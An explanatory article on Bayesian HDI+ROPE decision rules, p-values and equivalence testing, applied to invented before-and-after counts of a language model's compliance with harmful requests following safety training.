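# Bayesian interval and practical-equivalence rules for judging whether an AI model's behaviour has changed

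## What it means to ask whether a model's behaviour has changed

Developers of AI language models keep altering them by training them further on new examples, adding safety training, or rewriting the standing instructions a model receives at the start of every conversation. After each alteration, somebody has to judge from test results whether the model now behaves differently. Test results vary by chance, and statisticians disagree about how to handle this. One group of methods comes from Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and revises that distribution as data come in. These methods work out which sizes of change in behaviour are credible given the results, and compare them with a range of changes too small to matter.

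In an invented example, a team sends a model 100 harmful requests, such as requests for help with a fraud, and the model complies with 6. The team then trains it to refuse such requests and sends it 100 more, and it complies with 4. The safety training is an *intervention*, which means any deliberate change to a model whose effect is in question. Other interventions include fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and a new system prompt, which is the model's standing instructions. A model's *behaviour rate* is the share of its test responses that show a defined behaviour. Here the behaviour is complying with a harmful request, and the observed rate fell from 6% to 4%, or by 2 percentage points (pp).

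### Observed rates and true rates

The 2 pp fall was measured on 200 answers. The team wants to know how often the model gives in to harmful requests of this kind in general, including requests that weren't in the test. The 200 answers give only a rough estimate of that rate, because chance enters the test in two places.

One source of variation is the way the model answers. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and picks among them at random, so it may refuse a request and then comply with the same request a minute later. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models under 20 settings each. The settings differed in the random seed and in the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Responses were classified as refusal, partial help or full compliance, and depending on the model, between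 18% and 28% of the prompts did not get the same classification every time. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick the likeliest word, the classification changed for about 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the AI model that graded the answers.

The other is the choice of prompts. Some harmful requests are easier to refuse than others, and a different set of 100 would have held a different mix. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this *data noise*, to distinguish it from the *prediction noise* of random answering, and gives an example with only data noise. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both would give exactly the same answers if asked again. B is still not reliably better. If A can answer half of all such questions,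 the number it gets right in a fresh set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of 2 is not unusual. Fixing the model's random seed does not help, because the noise comes from the choice of questions.

A true behaviour rate has to be defined over some set of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating the prompts in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of prompts. The true rate is then the average over that whole population and over all the answers the model might give. This assumption is useful but not literally true in safety testing, because researchers write or select harmful prompts, and no register of all harmful requests exists to draw from. The true rate therefore applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. For example, a model that has learned to refuse blunt requests may do worse on disguised ones, and no statistical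 analysis of its answers to the blunt requests would reveal this.

An observed rate can differ from the true rate by chance. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is exactly 6% and each of 100 prompts is an independent draw, the model will give exactly 6 harmful answers only about one time in six, and 4 or fewer about 28% of the time. The team could therefore easily have seen its 4 harmful answers from a model with a true rate of 6%, and the earlier count of 6 was subject to the same chance variation.

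Real tests run into the same difficulty. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) drew two samples of answers from the same model to the same questions, so the true difference was zero. On 180 prompts about whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs, the two samples still typically differed by about 3 pp. Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests from a standard collection to measure refusals before and after fine-tuning. The unmodified Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of the time, and it refused 78.6% of the time after fine-tuning on correct medical advice that contained nothing harmful. Kaplan counts this 8.5 pp drop as within the noise because the test had only 35 requests, although other researchers have found that harmless training data can weaken refusals. Kaplan calculates that a test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting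 a shift only if the shift is at least 11 to 23 pp, depending on the models compared.

### Five invented results

The invented team's first pair of tests is Comparison 1 below. There are also three other comparisons and one single test. All five examples are invented and were chosen because methods of judging change behave differently on them.

| Invented result | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Observed rates | Observed change |
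|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | 6 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 6.0%, then 4.0% | −2.0 pp |
| Comparison 2 | 60 of 1,000 | 38 of 1,000 | 6.0%, then 3.8% | −2.2 pp |
| Comparison 3 | 60 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 6.0%, then 2.0% | −4.0 pp |
| Comparison 4 | 1,000 of 20,000 | 900 of 20,000 | 5.0%, then 4.5% | −0.5 pp |
| Result 5 | no earlier test | 0 of 100 | 0% | none |

Each count comes from one answer per prompt, with fresh prompts drawn independently for every test and a grader that makes no mistakes. Real test data rarely meet these conditions, because prompts come in related groups and training runs differ.

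Comparisons 1 and 2 show nearly the same fall at very different test sizes. The size matters because chance variation shrinks as a test grows. Its usual measure is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. For a test of $n$ independent answers with an observed rate $p$, Miller gives it as

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

At a rate of 6%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points for 100 answers and 0.75 points for 1,000. At a rate of 5%, it is 0.15 points for 20,000 answers. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many.

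The formula fails for Result 5. With no harmful answers, $p$ is zero, so the standard error is also zero, which wrongly implies that 100 prompts are enough to know the true rate exactly. A model with a true rate of 1% gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts about 37% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 3% does so about 5% of the time. Such results are common in safety testing, where the behaviour of interest is rare by design, so a method that cannot handle them is not much use there.

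### The statistical terms

In a before-and-after comparison, the unknown quantity is the change in the true rate, which is the rate after the intervention minus the rate before it. The *null value* is the particular value we test. Here it is a change of zero, which would mean that the safety training did not affect the rate of harmful answers.

Two of the standard tools belong to frequentist statistics, in which probabilities describe how often a given kind of data would occur over many repetitions. A *p-value* is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null value were true. For Comparison 1, that is the probability that two tests of 100 answers would differ by 2 pp or more, in either direction, if the training had not changed the true rate. It is not the probability that the training did nothing, since the calculation assumes that it did nothing. Greenland, Senn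 and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that the calculation also relies on many other assumptions, such as that the prompts were a random draw and that nobody picked this result for reporting because its p-value was small. If the team ran ten versions of its test and published the most striking one, a small p-value might reflect that selection rather than an effect of the training.

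A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. In Comparison 2, the model gave 38 harmful answers in 1,000 when tested after training. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed 3.8% gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 5.0%. The 95% describes the procedure over many tests, so it is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate.

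The Bayesian tools attach probabilities to the unknown quantity itself, and for that they need a starting point. The *prior* is the probability distribution over possible values of the quantity before the team sees the data. The team might think low rates of harmful answers likelier than high ones, because it knows similar models, or it might use a flat prior, on which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally credible. The *posterior* is the distribution after Bayes' rule has taken the data into account. For a rate $\theta$ the rule is

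$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta),$$

so each possible rate gains or loses credibility according to how probable it makes the data. Take the 4 harmful answers out of 100 in Comparison 1. They are about 3.7 times as probable if the true rate is 4% as if it is 8%. If the team held those two rates equally credible beforehand, it should now hold 4% to be 3.7 times as credible as 8%. The posterior is the outcome of doing this for all possible rates at once.

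A *credible interval* is a range that contains a stated share, usually 95%, of the posterior probability. With a flat prior, the 38 harmful answers in 1,000 give a 95% credible interval from 2.8% to 5.2%, leaving 2.5% of the probability on each side.

That is almost the same range as the confidence interval, but the two intervals support different conclusions. If the team accepts the prior, it can use the credible interval to say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 2.8% and 5.2%. The confidence interval needs no prior and does not justify that conclusion, though most people read it as if it did. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to methodology instructors. They found this mistake widespread in all groups,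 along with that of treating a p-value as the probability of a hypothesis.

### Zero change, size of change, change that matters

Someone who asks whether a model's behaviour has changed may be asking any of these:

- Is the change exactly zero?
- How large is the change?
- Is the change large enough to matter?

P-values are used to test whether the change is exactly zero. This is sometimes the right question. In Kaplan's comparison of a model with itself, the correct answer is zero, and any other reading means that something is wrong with the measurement. The question also matters to a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped the model behind an unchanged name. It is less interesting after an intervention. Training alters a model's parameters, so the rate of harmful answers is very unlikely to stay exactly the same, and the team could guess this before testing.

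Measuring the size of a change requires an estimate with a range around it, which confidence intervals and credible intervals provide. Judging whether the change matters also requires a margin that separates negligible changes from important ones. The team cannot derive this margin from the test data, because it depends on how much damage harmful answers do and on what the team would do differently in response to a change.

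The three questions can get different answers from a single data set. In *Not All Claims are Created Equal*, Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) compared two question-answering systems on 2,376 questions. One got 72.4% right and the other 68.9%. The p-value was 0.0037, so a gap that large would be very surprising if the systems were equally accurate. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior gave a credible interval of 0.9 to 6.1 pp for the true gap. The researchers then supposed that a gap under 1 pp is too small to matter. Because the interval extended just below 1 pp, they declined to conclude that the gap was large enough to matter, although the same analysis gave only a 2.7% probability that it was under 1 pp. A reader who saw only the p-value would not have known that the gap might be too small to matter. They advise deciding which claim one wants to support before choosing a statistical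 method, and this advice also applies to before-and-after tests of a single model.

Confusing the questions leads to errors in both directions. Greenland and colleagues warn against taking a statistically significant result for an important one, since very minor effects can be significant in a large study. They also warn against taking a non-significant result as evidence of a small effect, since noise can hide even a large effect in a small study. The second mistake is easy to make with Comparison 1. Its tests are so small that a true fall of several points and a true rise are both hard to rule out, and "no significant change" would not convey that uncertainty. Comparison 4 has 20,000 answers on each side, so it can detect a much smaller change, and the difficulty is deciding whether half a percentage point matters. A true fall of 0.5 pp means 5,000 fewer harmful answers a week for a public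 chatbot that receives a million harmful requests a week, but only one fewer every four years for an internal tool that receives fifty a year.

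## How the interval rule works

John Kruschke, a psychologist at Indiana University, proposed a rule for judging whether a change is large enough to matter. It compares two ranges. The *highest density interval* (HDI) contains the most credible sizes of the change given the test results. The *region of practical equivalence* (ROPE) contains the changes close enough to zero to count as zero for the purpose at hand.

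Suppose the invented team decides that a change of less than 1 pp in either direction is too small to matter. Its ROPE then runs from −1 to +1 pp. The team has to choose this range before it sees the results.

### The rule and where it came from

Kruschke gives his fullest account of the rule in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (2018). It has three possible outcomes:

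- If the whole 95% HDI lies outside the ROPE, reject the null value.
- If the whole 95% HDI lies inside the ROPE, accept the null value for practical purposes.
- Otherwise, stay undecided.

For the team, the null value is a change of zero, so the verdicts are "changed", "practically unchanged" and "undecided". Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, write the rule in set notation, which in the team's terms becomes

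$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{changed} & \text{if } \mathrm{HDI} \cap \mathrm{ROPE} = \varnothing \\ \text{practically unchanged} & \text{if } \mathrm{HDI} \subset \mathrm{ROPE} \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line means that the HDI and the ROPE share no values, and the second means that every value in the HDI is also in the ROPE.

Kruschke developed the rule over several publications. His 2018 article traces it to a paper he published in 2010, but Etz and colleagues cite *Bayesian Assessment of Null Values Via Parameter Estimation and Model Comparison* (2011) as the first description. They object to the rule because its verdict can depend on the scale of measurement. The 2011 article compared two Bayesian ways to test a null value. One uses *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.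 The other estimates the quantity of interest and checks whether the null value is among its most credible values. The HDI+ROPE rule grew out of this estimation approach. In *Bayesian estimation supersedes the t test* (2013), Kruschke offered the rule as a replacement for the t test, the standard p-value test for a difference between two averages. He claimed as one advantage that it can accept a null value, which a t test cannot do.

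Medical statisticians used ranges like the ROPE in the 1970s, before the rule existed, to judge whether two treatments were equivalent.

Kruschke's blog post *Bayesian assessment of null values* (2016) gives two reasons for using a ROPE. First, it lets the team accept a change of zero. Without it, the team could never do more than fail to reject zero, because no finite amount of data shrinks an interval to a single point. Second, the ROPE makes the verdict correct in the long run. As data accumulate, the HDI narrows around the true change and ends up wholly inside or wholly outside the ROPE, unless the true change is exactly on the ROPE's edge, in which case most tests stay undecided however large they are. If the team instead used no ROPE and rejected zero whenever the HDI excluded it, it would wrongly announce a change in about 5% of tests of an unchanged model, and larger tests would not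 reduce that share.

### What "highest density" means

The posterior for the change is a curve over all possible changes. The height of the curve at a value is the *density* there, and the area under a stretch of the curve is the probability that the true change lies in that stretch. An HDI holds a stated share of the probability, and every value inside it has a higher density than any value outside it. The 95% share is a convention, and the rule works with other shares too. If $\delta$ is the change, the definition that Etz and colleagues give is

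$$\mathrm{HDI} = \{\delta : p(\delta \mid \text{data}) > k\},$$

with $k$ chosen so that the set holds 95% of the probability. One can picture $k$ as a horizontal line that starts at the top of the curve and moves down. It stops when the values for which the curve is above the line have a combined probability of 95%.

Kruschke uses density as a measure of credibility, so he describes the values in the HDI as the 95% most credible ones. The more familiar equal-tailed interval, which leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side, can exclude some of those values. In Result 5, for example, the model gave no harmful answers to 100 prompts. With a flat prior, the posterior for its rate of harmful answers is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. The 95% HDI runs from 0% to 2.9%. The equal-tailed interval runs from 0.03% to 3.6%, so it excludes zero, the most credible rate, and includes rates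 above 3% that are much less credible. The two intervals are identical for a symmetric posterior with a single peak, and they differ by less than 0.1 pp for the changes in Comparisons 1 to 4.

When the posterior has a single peak, the HDI is also the shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability. If a 95% interval has a higher density at its left end than at its right, moving both ends slightly to the left adds more probability than it removes, so the interval can then be made a little shorter and still hold 95%. Shifting the interval stops helping only when the density is the same at both ends.

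Schwaferts and Augustin (2020), in *Bayesian Decisions using Regions of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, reach the same interval by treating the choice as a problem of minimising a loss. For an interval from $a$ to $b$, the loss is its length plus a fixed penalty $c$ if the interval misses the true value:

$$L(\delta, [a,b]) = (b - a) + c \cdot 1(\delta \notin [a,b]).$$

The last factor is 1 if the interval misses and 0 if it does not. Extending the interval by a tiny step adds the length of that step to the loss and lowers the expected penalty by $c$ times the density times the same length. Extending it therefore reduces the expected loss as long as the density is above $1/c$, and the best interval contains exactly the values whose density is above $1/c$. This loss explains where the HDI comes from, but few people would choose it to describe a practical decision, since the width of an interval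 rarely does anyone any harm. Schwaferts and Augustin themselves call the decision-theoretic foundation of Kruschke's rule "rather artificial".

### From test counts to an interval

To get an HDI, the team first needs a posterior for each of the two rates. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of harmful answers in one test, with $N$ answers of which $z$ are harmful. If the answers are independent, each harmful answer has probability $\theta$ and each harmless one has probability $1-\theta$. The probability of the data, seen as a function of $\theta$, is the *likelihood*, and it is proportional to

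$$\theta^{z}(1-\theta)^{N-z}.$$

A convenient prior for a rate is the *Beta distribution*, which has two settings, $a$ and $b$, and a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and the exponents add:

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1} \times \theta^{z}(1-\theta)^{N-z} = \theta^{z+a-1}(1-\theta)^{N-z+b-1}.$$

The result is again a Beta distribution, with settings $z+a$ and $N-z+b$. The update adds the number of harmful answers to $a$ and the number of harmless ones to $b$. Setting both $a$ and $b$ to 1 gives the flat prior.

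The online chapter *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, which works through a chapter of Kruschke's textbook in code, gives an example with only one rate. It tests whether a coin is fair after 325 heads in 500 flips, with a ROPE from 45% to 55% heads. A flat prior gives a Beta(326, 176) posterior. The program finds the 95% HDI by trying different splits of the excluded 5% between the two tails and keeping the one that gives the shortest interval. The HDI runs from 60.8% to 69.1%, wholly above the ROPE, so the verdict is that the coin is not fair.

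The team has two rates, and the difference between two Beta-distributed quantities has no equally simple formula. The usual solution is to simulate it. For Comparison 1, with 6 harmful answers out of 100 before the safety training and 4 out of 100 after it, the steps are:

1. Write down the likelihood for each test, as above.
2. Choose a prior for each rate. With flat priors, the posterior is Beta(7, 95) for the rate before training and Beta(5, 97) for the rate after it.
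3. Draw 100,000 random values from each posterior.
4. Pair the draws and subtract the "before" value from the "after" value. A pair of 7.4% and 3.9%, for instance, gives a change of −3.5 pp. The 100,000 differences are a sample from the posterior for the change.
5. Sort the differences from lowest to highest.
6. Measure the distance from each difference to the one 95,000 places further up the list. There are 5,000 such windows, and the ends of the shortest one are the estimated limits of the HDI.

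The draws can be paired at random here because the two tests used separate prompts and the two rates have independent priors. Independent priors are debatable for two versions of the same model, since a team that knows the old rate usually has some idea of the new one.

The shortest-window method goes back to Chen and Shao's *Monte Carlo Estimation of Bayesian Credible and HPD Intervals* (1999). (HPD, "highest probability density", is another name for the HDI.) It takes only a few lines of code, but the limits vary slightly from one simulation to the next. Meredith and Kruschke recommend 10,000 independent draws for a 95% interval in *hdi {HDInterval}*, the documentation for a program that computes HDIs. The blog post *Shortest posterior intervals* (2020) gives similar code and raises the concern that picking the minimum of many noisy widths adds avoidable error, which some smoothing should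 reduce. The error matters most when a limit of the HDI is close to a limit of the ROPE, since a small shift could then change the verdict. The team can reduce the error by drawing more values, which takes little computing time.

The method can also fail if the posterior has two well-separated peaks. The highest-density values may then form two separate ranges, while the shortest window is always a single range. R Documentation's *HPDinterval {coda}* therefore limits its claim to distributions that are "not severely multimodal". Each posterior in the team's four comparisons has one peak.

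### Verdicts on the four comparisons

With flat priors and a ROPE of ±1 pp, the rule gives these verdicts on the invented results:

| Invented result | Harmful answers before and after | 95% HDI for the change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | 6 of 100, then 4 of 100 | −8.5 to +4.5 pp | Undecided |
| Comparison 2 | 60 of 1,000, then 38 of 1,000 | −4.1 to −0.3 pp | Undecided |
| Comparison 3 | 60 of 1,000, then 20 of 1,000 | −5.7 to −2.3 pp | Changed |
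| Comparison 4 | 1,000 of 20,000, then 900 of 20,000 | −0.9 to −0.1 pp | Practically unchanged |

Kruschke's 2018 article illustrates the rule with a figure showing six ways an HDI can lie relative to a ROPE. The four comparisons match four of the six.

Comparison 3 is a clear case for rejecting the null value. Even the smallest fall within its HDI, 2.3 pp, is more than twice the largest fall the team regards as negligible.

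Comparison 4 is more surprising. Its HDI excludes zero, and the posterior probability that the rate fell at all is about 99%, yet the verdict is "practically unchanged" because every value in the HDI is a fall of less than 1 pp. Kruschke stresses this configuration because it shows how the two ranges differ. The HDI contains the most credible changes, and the ROPE contains the changes considered negligible.

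In Comparison 2 the HDI also excludes zero, yet the verdict is "undecided". Under the common practice of rejecting zero whenever it lies outside the interval, the team would declare a change. Under Kruschke's rule it cannot, because falls of between 0.3 and 1 pp are still among the most credible values and the team has said that it doesn't care about falls of that size. The posterior probability of a fall of more than 1 pp is about 89%, so "undecided" does not mean that the evidence is evenly balanced. The rule gives this verdict for any partial overlap between the HDI and the ROPE, whether large or small.

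The HDI for Comparison 1 extends well beyond the ROPE on both sides. The training might have cut the rate by 8 pp, raised it by 4 pp, or had a negligible effect. The posterior probability is about 62% for a fall of more than 1 pp and about 18% for a rise of more than 1 pp. Zero should not be accepted just because it lies well inside the HDI, since the HDI also contains many changes that would matter a great deal.

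The two remaining configurations both have the null value inside the HDI. In one, the whole HDI fits inside the ROPE, and the verdict is to accept the null value. In a second coin example from the online chapter, 490 heads in 1,000 flips give an HDI from 45.9% to 52.1%, which contains 50% and stays within the ROPE of 45% to 55%. In the other configuration, the HDI extends past one edge of the ROPE. If the team's HDI ran from −3 to +0.5 pp, for example, the team would have to stay undecided, because the training might have made no difference or might have caused a fall of 3 pp.

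The width of the HDI limits which verdicts a test can produce. The team's ROPE is 2 pp wide, and the HDI for Comparison 2 is 3.8 pp wide, too wide to fit inside it. With an HDI that wide, the test could have led to "changed" or "undecided" but never to "practically unchanged". Comparison 4 has 20 times as many answers on each side, and its HDI is 0.8 pp wide, narrow enough to fit inside the ROPE.

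### What it means to accept a change of zero

Kruschke uses "accept" to mean that the estimated change is close enough to zero, and precise enough, for the team to treat it as zero for the purpose that the ROPE reflects. The best estimate for Comparison 4 is still a fall of 0.5 pp. The verdict could also be wrong, because even if the prior and the model of the data are right, there is about a 1% probability that the true fall is larger than 1 pp.

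Acceptance also doesn't imply that the training was useless. A fall of half a percentage point may be worth having if the training was cheap, and someone who thinks so would want a narrower ROPE. Schwaferts and Augustin prefer not to use the terms "accept" and "reject" because they can distract people from the real-world decision. They recommend stating the possible actions explicitly. The team might specify beforehand that "practically unchanged" means carrying on with its existing safeguards and "changed" means repeating its full safety review. It would then have to consider whether ±1 pp is a sensible dividing line between those two actions.

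In Kruschke's worked example, one data set yields both an acceptance and a rejection. He generated artificial IQ scores for two groups, of 498 and 468 people, as if one group had taken a drug meant to make people smarter and the other a placebo. His model estimated the average and the spread of the scores in each group, plus a fifth quantity that allows for outliers. Because the model was more complicated than a pair of rates, he drew the posterior samples with *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a simulation method in which each draw depends on the one before. He set the ROPE at ±1.5 IQ points, a tenth of the usual standard deviation of IQ scores, for both the difference in averages and the difference in spread.

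The most credible difference between the averages was 3.8 points. Its HDI lay wholly above the ROPE, so Kruschke rejected a difference of zero. The most credible difference between the spreads was −0.03 points. Its HDI lay wholly inside the ROPE, so he accepted a difference of zero. The imaginary drug had shifted the scores without making them noticeably more or less variable. Each verdict applies to only one quantity, so a team that wants to know whether safety training altered both the rate of harmful answers and the average length of refusals needs a ROPE for each.

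Kruschke devised the rule but advises against using it where an estimate would do. In his 2018 article, he argues that yes-or-no decisions encourage people to ignore the size of an effect and the uncertainty of the estimate. He makes an exception when a decision has to be made, such as whether to recommend a medical treatment. In his textbook, as quoted in the online chapter, he adds that the Bayesian part of the analysis ends with the posterior. Comparing the posterior with the ROPE is a separate step that doesn't use Bayes' rule, and it reduces the whole distribution to a single verdict.

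In the team's results, Comparisons 1 and 2 both end in "undecided", yet the first is compatible with a substantial rise in harmful answers, while in the second any rise is unlikely. Reporting the HDI as well as the verdict preserves this difference and lets readers apply their own ROPE. If a reader regards only changes below 0.2 pp as negligible, the HDI of −4.1 to −0.3 pp in Comparison 2 lies wholly outside the ROPE, and the verdict is "changed".

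## What p-value tests say about the same results

Few people who compare language models compute an HDI. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues reviewed the 439 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 73 used p-values, 6 used confidence intervals and none used HDIs. The invented team could run an ordinary significance test, as the 73 papers did.

The usual test for two rates starts by supposing that the training made no difference. Both tests then measure the same true rate, and the best estimate of it is the pooled rate $\tilde p$, the share of harmful answers in both tests taken together. The test divides the observed change by the standard error that this pooled rate implies:

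$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

In Comparison 2 the model gave 98 harmful answers out of 2,000, so $\tilde p$ is 4.9% and the standard error is 0.97 pp. The observed fall of 2.2 pp is 2.28 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.023. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" and reject the null value when the p-value is below 0.05.

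| Invented result | Observed change | z | p-value | Significant? | Interval verdict (ROPE ±1 pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | −2.0 pp | −0.65 | 0.52 | No | Undecided |
| Comparison 2 | −2.2 pp | −2.28 | 0.023 | Yes | Undecided |
| Comparison 3 | −4.0 pp | −4.56 | 0.000005 | Yes | Changed |
| Comparison 4 | −0.5 pp | −2.35 | 0.019 | Yes | Practically unchanged |

Comparisons 2 and 4 have almost the same p-value, although the observed fall in Comparison 2 is more than four times as large. Someone who saw only the p-values could not tell the two results apart.

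### Why the verdicts differ

The p-value measures how well the data fit a change of exactly zero. In Comparison 2, the data fit zero change badly, but they fit a fall of 1 pp, the edge of the ROPE, much better, because it is only 1.2 standard errors from the observed fall. The test therefore justifies the claim that the rate fell, but it doesn't show whether the fall was large enough to matter.

In Comparison 4, the observed fall of 0.5 pp is halfway between no change and a fall of 1 pp, 2.35 standard errors from each. The significance test and the interval rule are both right about this result, because the rate very probably fell and very probably fell by less than 1 pp.

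The word "significant" makes such results easy to misread. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues asked 55 language-processing researchers what they would expect if an abstract claimed that one system "significantly improves" over another. About 82% expected a hypothesis test, and 57% expected a notable improvement. Calling Comparison 4 "significant" would accurately report its hypothesis test but mislead readers who expect a notable improvement.

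### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of no change

Comparison 1's p-value of 0.52 does not show that the safety training did nothing. The observed fall was 2 pp, and a fall of 4 pp is as far from that as zero is, so testing the hypothesis of a 4 pp fall also gives a p-value of about 0.52. If a p-value of 0.52 were evidence that nothing changed, it would be equally good evidence that the training removed two-thirds of the harmful answers.

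Tests this small miss most real changes. If training had halved the rate from 6% to 3%, comparing two tests of 100 answers each would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 15% of the time. In *Beyond “non-significant” results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call reporting non-significant results as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens gives an example in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online textbook. Researchers tire people by making them carry heavy boxes and want to show that this does not affect their mood. With 15 people in each group, average mood differs by 0.32 points on a rating scale, and the p-value is 0.42. If the averages and spreads were exactly the same with 200 people in each group, the p-value would be 0.003, only because the difference would be measured more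 precisely.

### Meehl's paradox

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that with significance testing, collecting more data makes for a weaker test of a theory. In physics, a theory usually predicts a number, so more precise measurements make a wrong theory more likely to fail. A theory in psychology usually predicts only that two groups differ. Two groups almost always differ a little, so more data make the prediction easier to confirm, whether or not the theory has any merit.

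Meehl used data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school students to support the claim that groups almost always differ. He and a colleague compared 45 miscellaneous variables in pairs, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs.

The team would have the same problem if it kept enlarging its tests. If the observed rates are 5.0% before training and 4.5% after, the p-value is 0.60 with 1,000 answers on each side, 0.019 with 20,000 and less than one in a million with 100,000. With a million answers on each side, even a fall from 5.0% to 4.9% has a p-value of about 0.001. A developer who uses enough test prompts is therefore almost sure to find support for the claim that training caused "some change".

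A significant result can be weak support for a theory even when the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change. Meehl imagined drawing theories and experiments at random from separate urns, so that the theories had no connection with the results. If every experiment has some true effect, a theory that predicts its direction will be right half the time by luck, and a large enough study will detect the effect. He compared crediting such a theory to being impressed by a forecast of rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days of the month. If a worthless training method slightly raises or lowers the rate of harmful answers at random, a small test has roughly a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall, and that chance approaches 50% as the test grows.

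Meehl conceded that his argument is less convincing for randomized experiments, though he still expected small effects nearly everywhere. The concession matters little for language models, because further training changes the parameters that produce every answer. In the blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman restates the paradox and concludes that rejecting a null value nobody believed shows only that there are now enough data to estimate a bigger model.

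One reader replied to Gelman that a directional prediction can still be a serious test if the opposite result could plausibly happen. This is a fair point about safety training when there is a real risk that a new method will raise the rate of harmful answers. A clear fall in that rate is then informative, and with more data the team is more likely to catch a method that backfires. The point is much weaker if the team would be content with any fall, however small.

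Serlin and Lapsley (1985) gave an early answer to Meehl in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, which they called the "good-enough principle". They proposed that researchers should put a belt of good-enough values around a prediction and judge the result against it. The ROPE is a belt of this kind around zero. Once the team has to show a change of more than 1 pp, a training method whose true effect is 0.1 pp becomes less likely to pass as the tests get larger.

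### Equivalence testing with p-values

P-value tests can also use a negligible range. Lakens traces the idea to Hodges and Lehmann, who suggested in 1954 that researchers test whether two averages differ by more than the smallest difference of practical interest. Drug researchers later developed this into the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST, which uses p-values to show that a difference lies within stated margins.

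TOST reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary test supposes that there is no change and looks for evidence against that. TOST supposes that there is a change large enough to matter and looks for evidence against that. For Comparison 4, with a standard error of 0.213 pp, the steps are:

1. Fix the margins before seeing the data. The team uses the limits of its ROPE, −1 and +1 pp.
2. Suppose that the true change is a fall of 1 pp or more. The observed change of −0.5 pp is 0.5 pp above that limit, or 2.35 standard errors. The one-sided p-value is 0.009.
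3. Suppose that the true change is a rise of 1 pp or more. The observed change is 1.5 pp below that limit, or 7.05 standard errors, and the one-sided p-value is far below one in a million.
4. If both p-values are below 0.05, conclude that the change lies within the margins. Report the larger one, here 0.009.

Comparison 4 passes TOST, which matches the interval rule's result that the model is practically unchanged. Comparison 1 fails because its p-values are 0.63 against a fall of 1 pp or more and 0.17 against a rise of 1 pp or more, so the team can rule out neither. TOST thus distinguishes a change shown to be small from one measured too poorly to judge, which a careless reader of significance tests would confuse.

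In Lakens's mood example, with a margin of half a scale point, the TOST p-value is 0.33 with 15 people in each group and 0.048 with 200. Like Comparison 4, the larger study is significant on both tests, so mood differs, but by less than the researchers care about. Lakens advises against reporting such a result as "no effect". He recommends always stating the margins, because a reader who disagrees with them may also disagree with the conclusion.

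### Why 90% and not 95%

As a shortcut for TOST, the team can compute a 90% confidence interval for the change and check whether it lies wholly within the margins. For Comparison 4, the interval runs from −0.85 to −0.15 pp, which is wholly within them.

TOST corresponds to a 90% interval because each of its two one-sided tests uses a 5% threshold. Each test rules out a limit that is more than 1.645 standard errors from the observed change. An interval that extends 1.645 standard errors in both directions leaves out 5% on each side, so it is a 90% interval. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the change has to pass both. If the training caused a large fall, TOST can wrongly find the change negligible only if the test against a large fall wrongly rules one out, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a large rise.

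Kruschke's HDI+ROPE rule uses a 95% interval only by convention. This is wider than the 90% interval TOST uses, which makes it harder to accept a null value. In the mood study with 200 people per group, the 90% interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142, just inside the margins of ±0.5, but the 95% interval extends past the lower margin to −0.53. TOST therefore gives "equivalent", while the HDI+ROPE rule with a flat prior would give "undecided". Lakens notes that the two methods would agree exactly if the prior were uniform and both used the same interval width.

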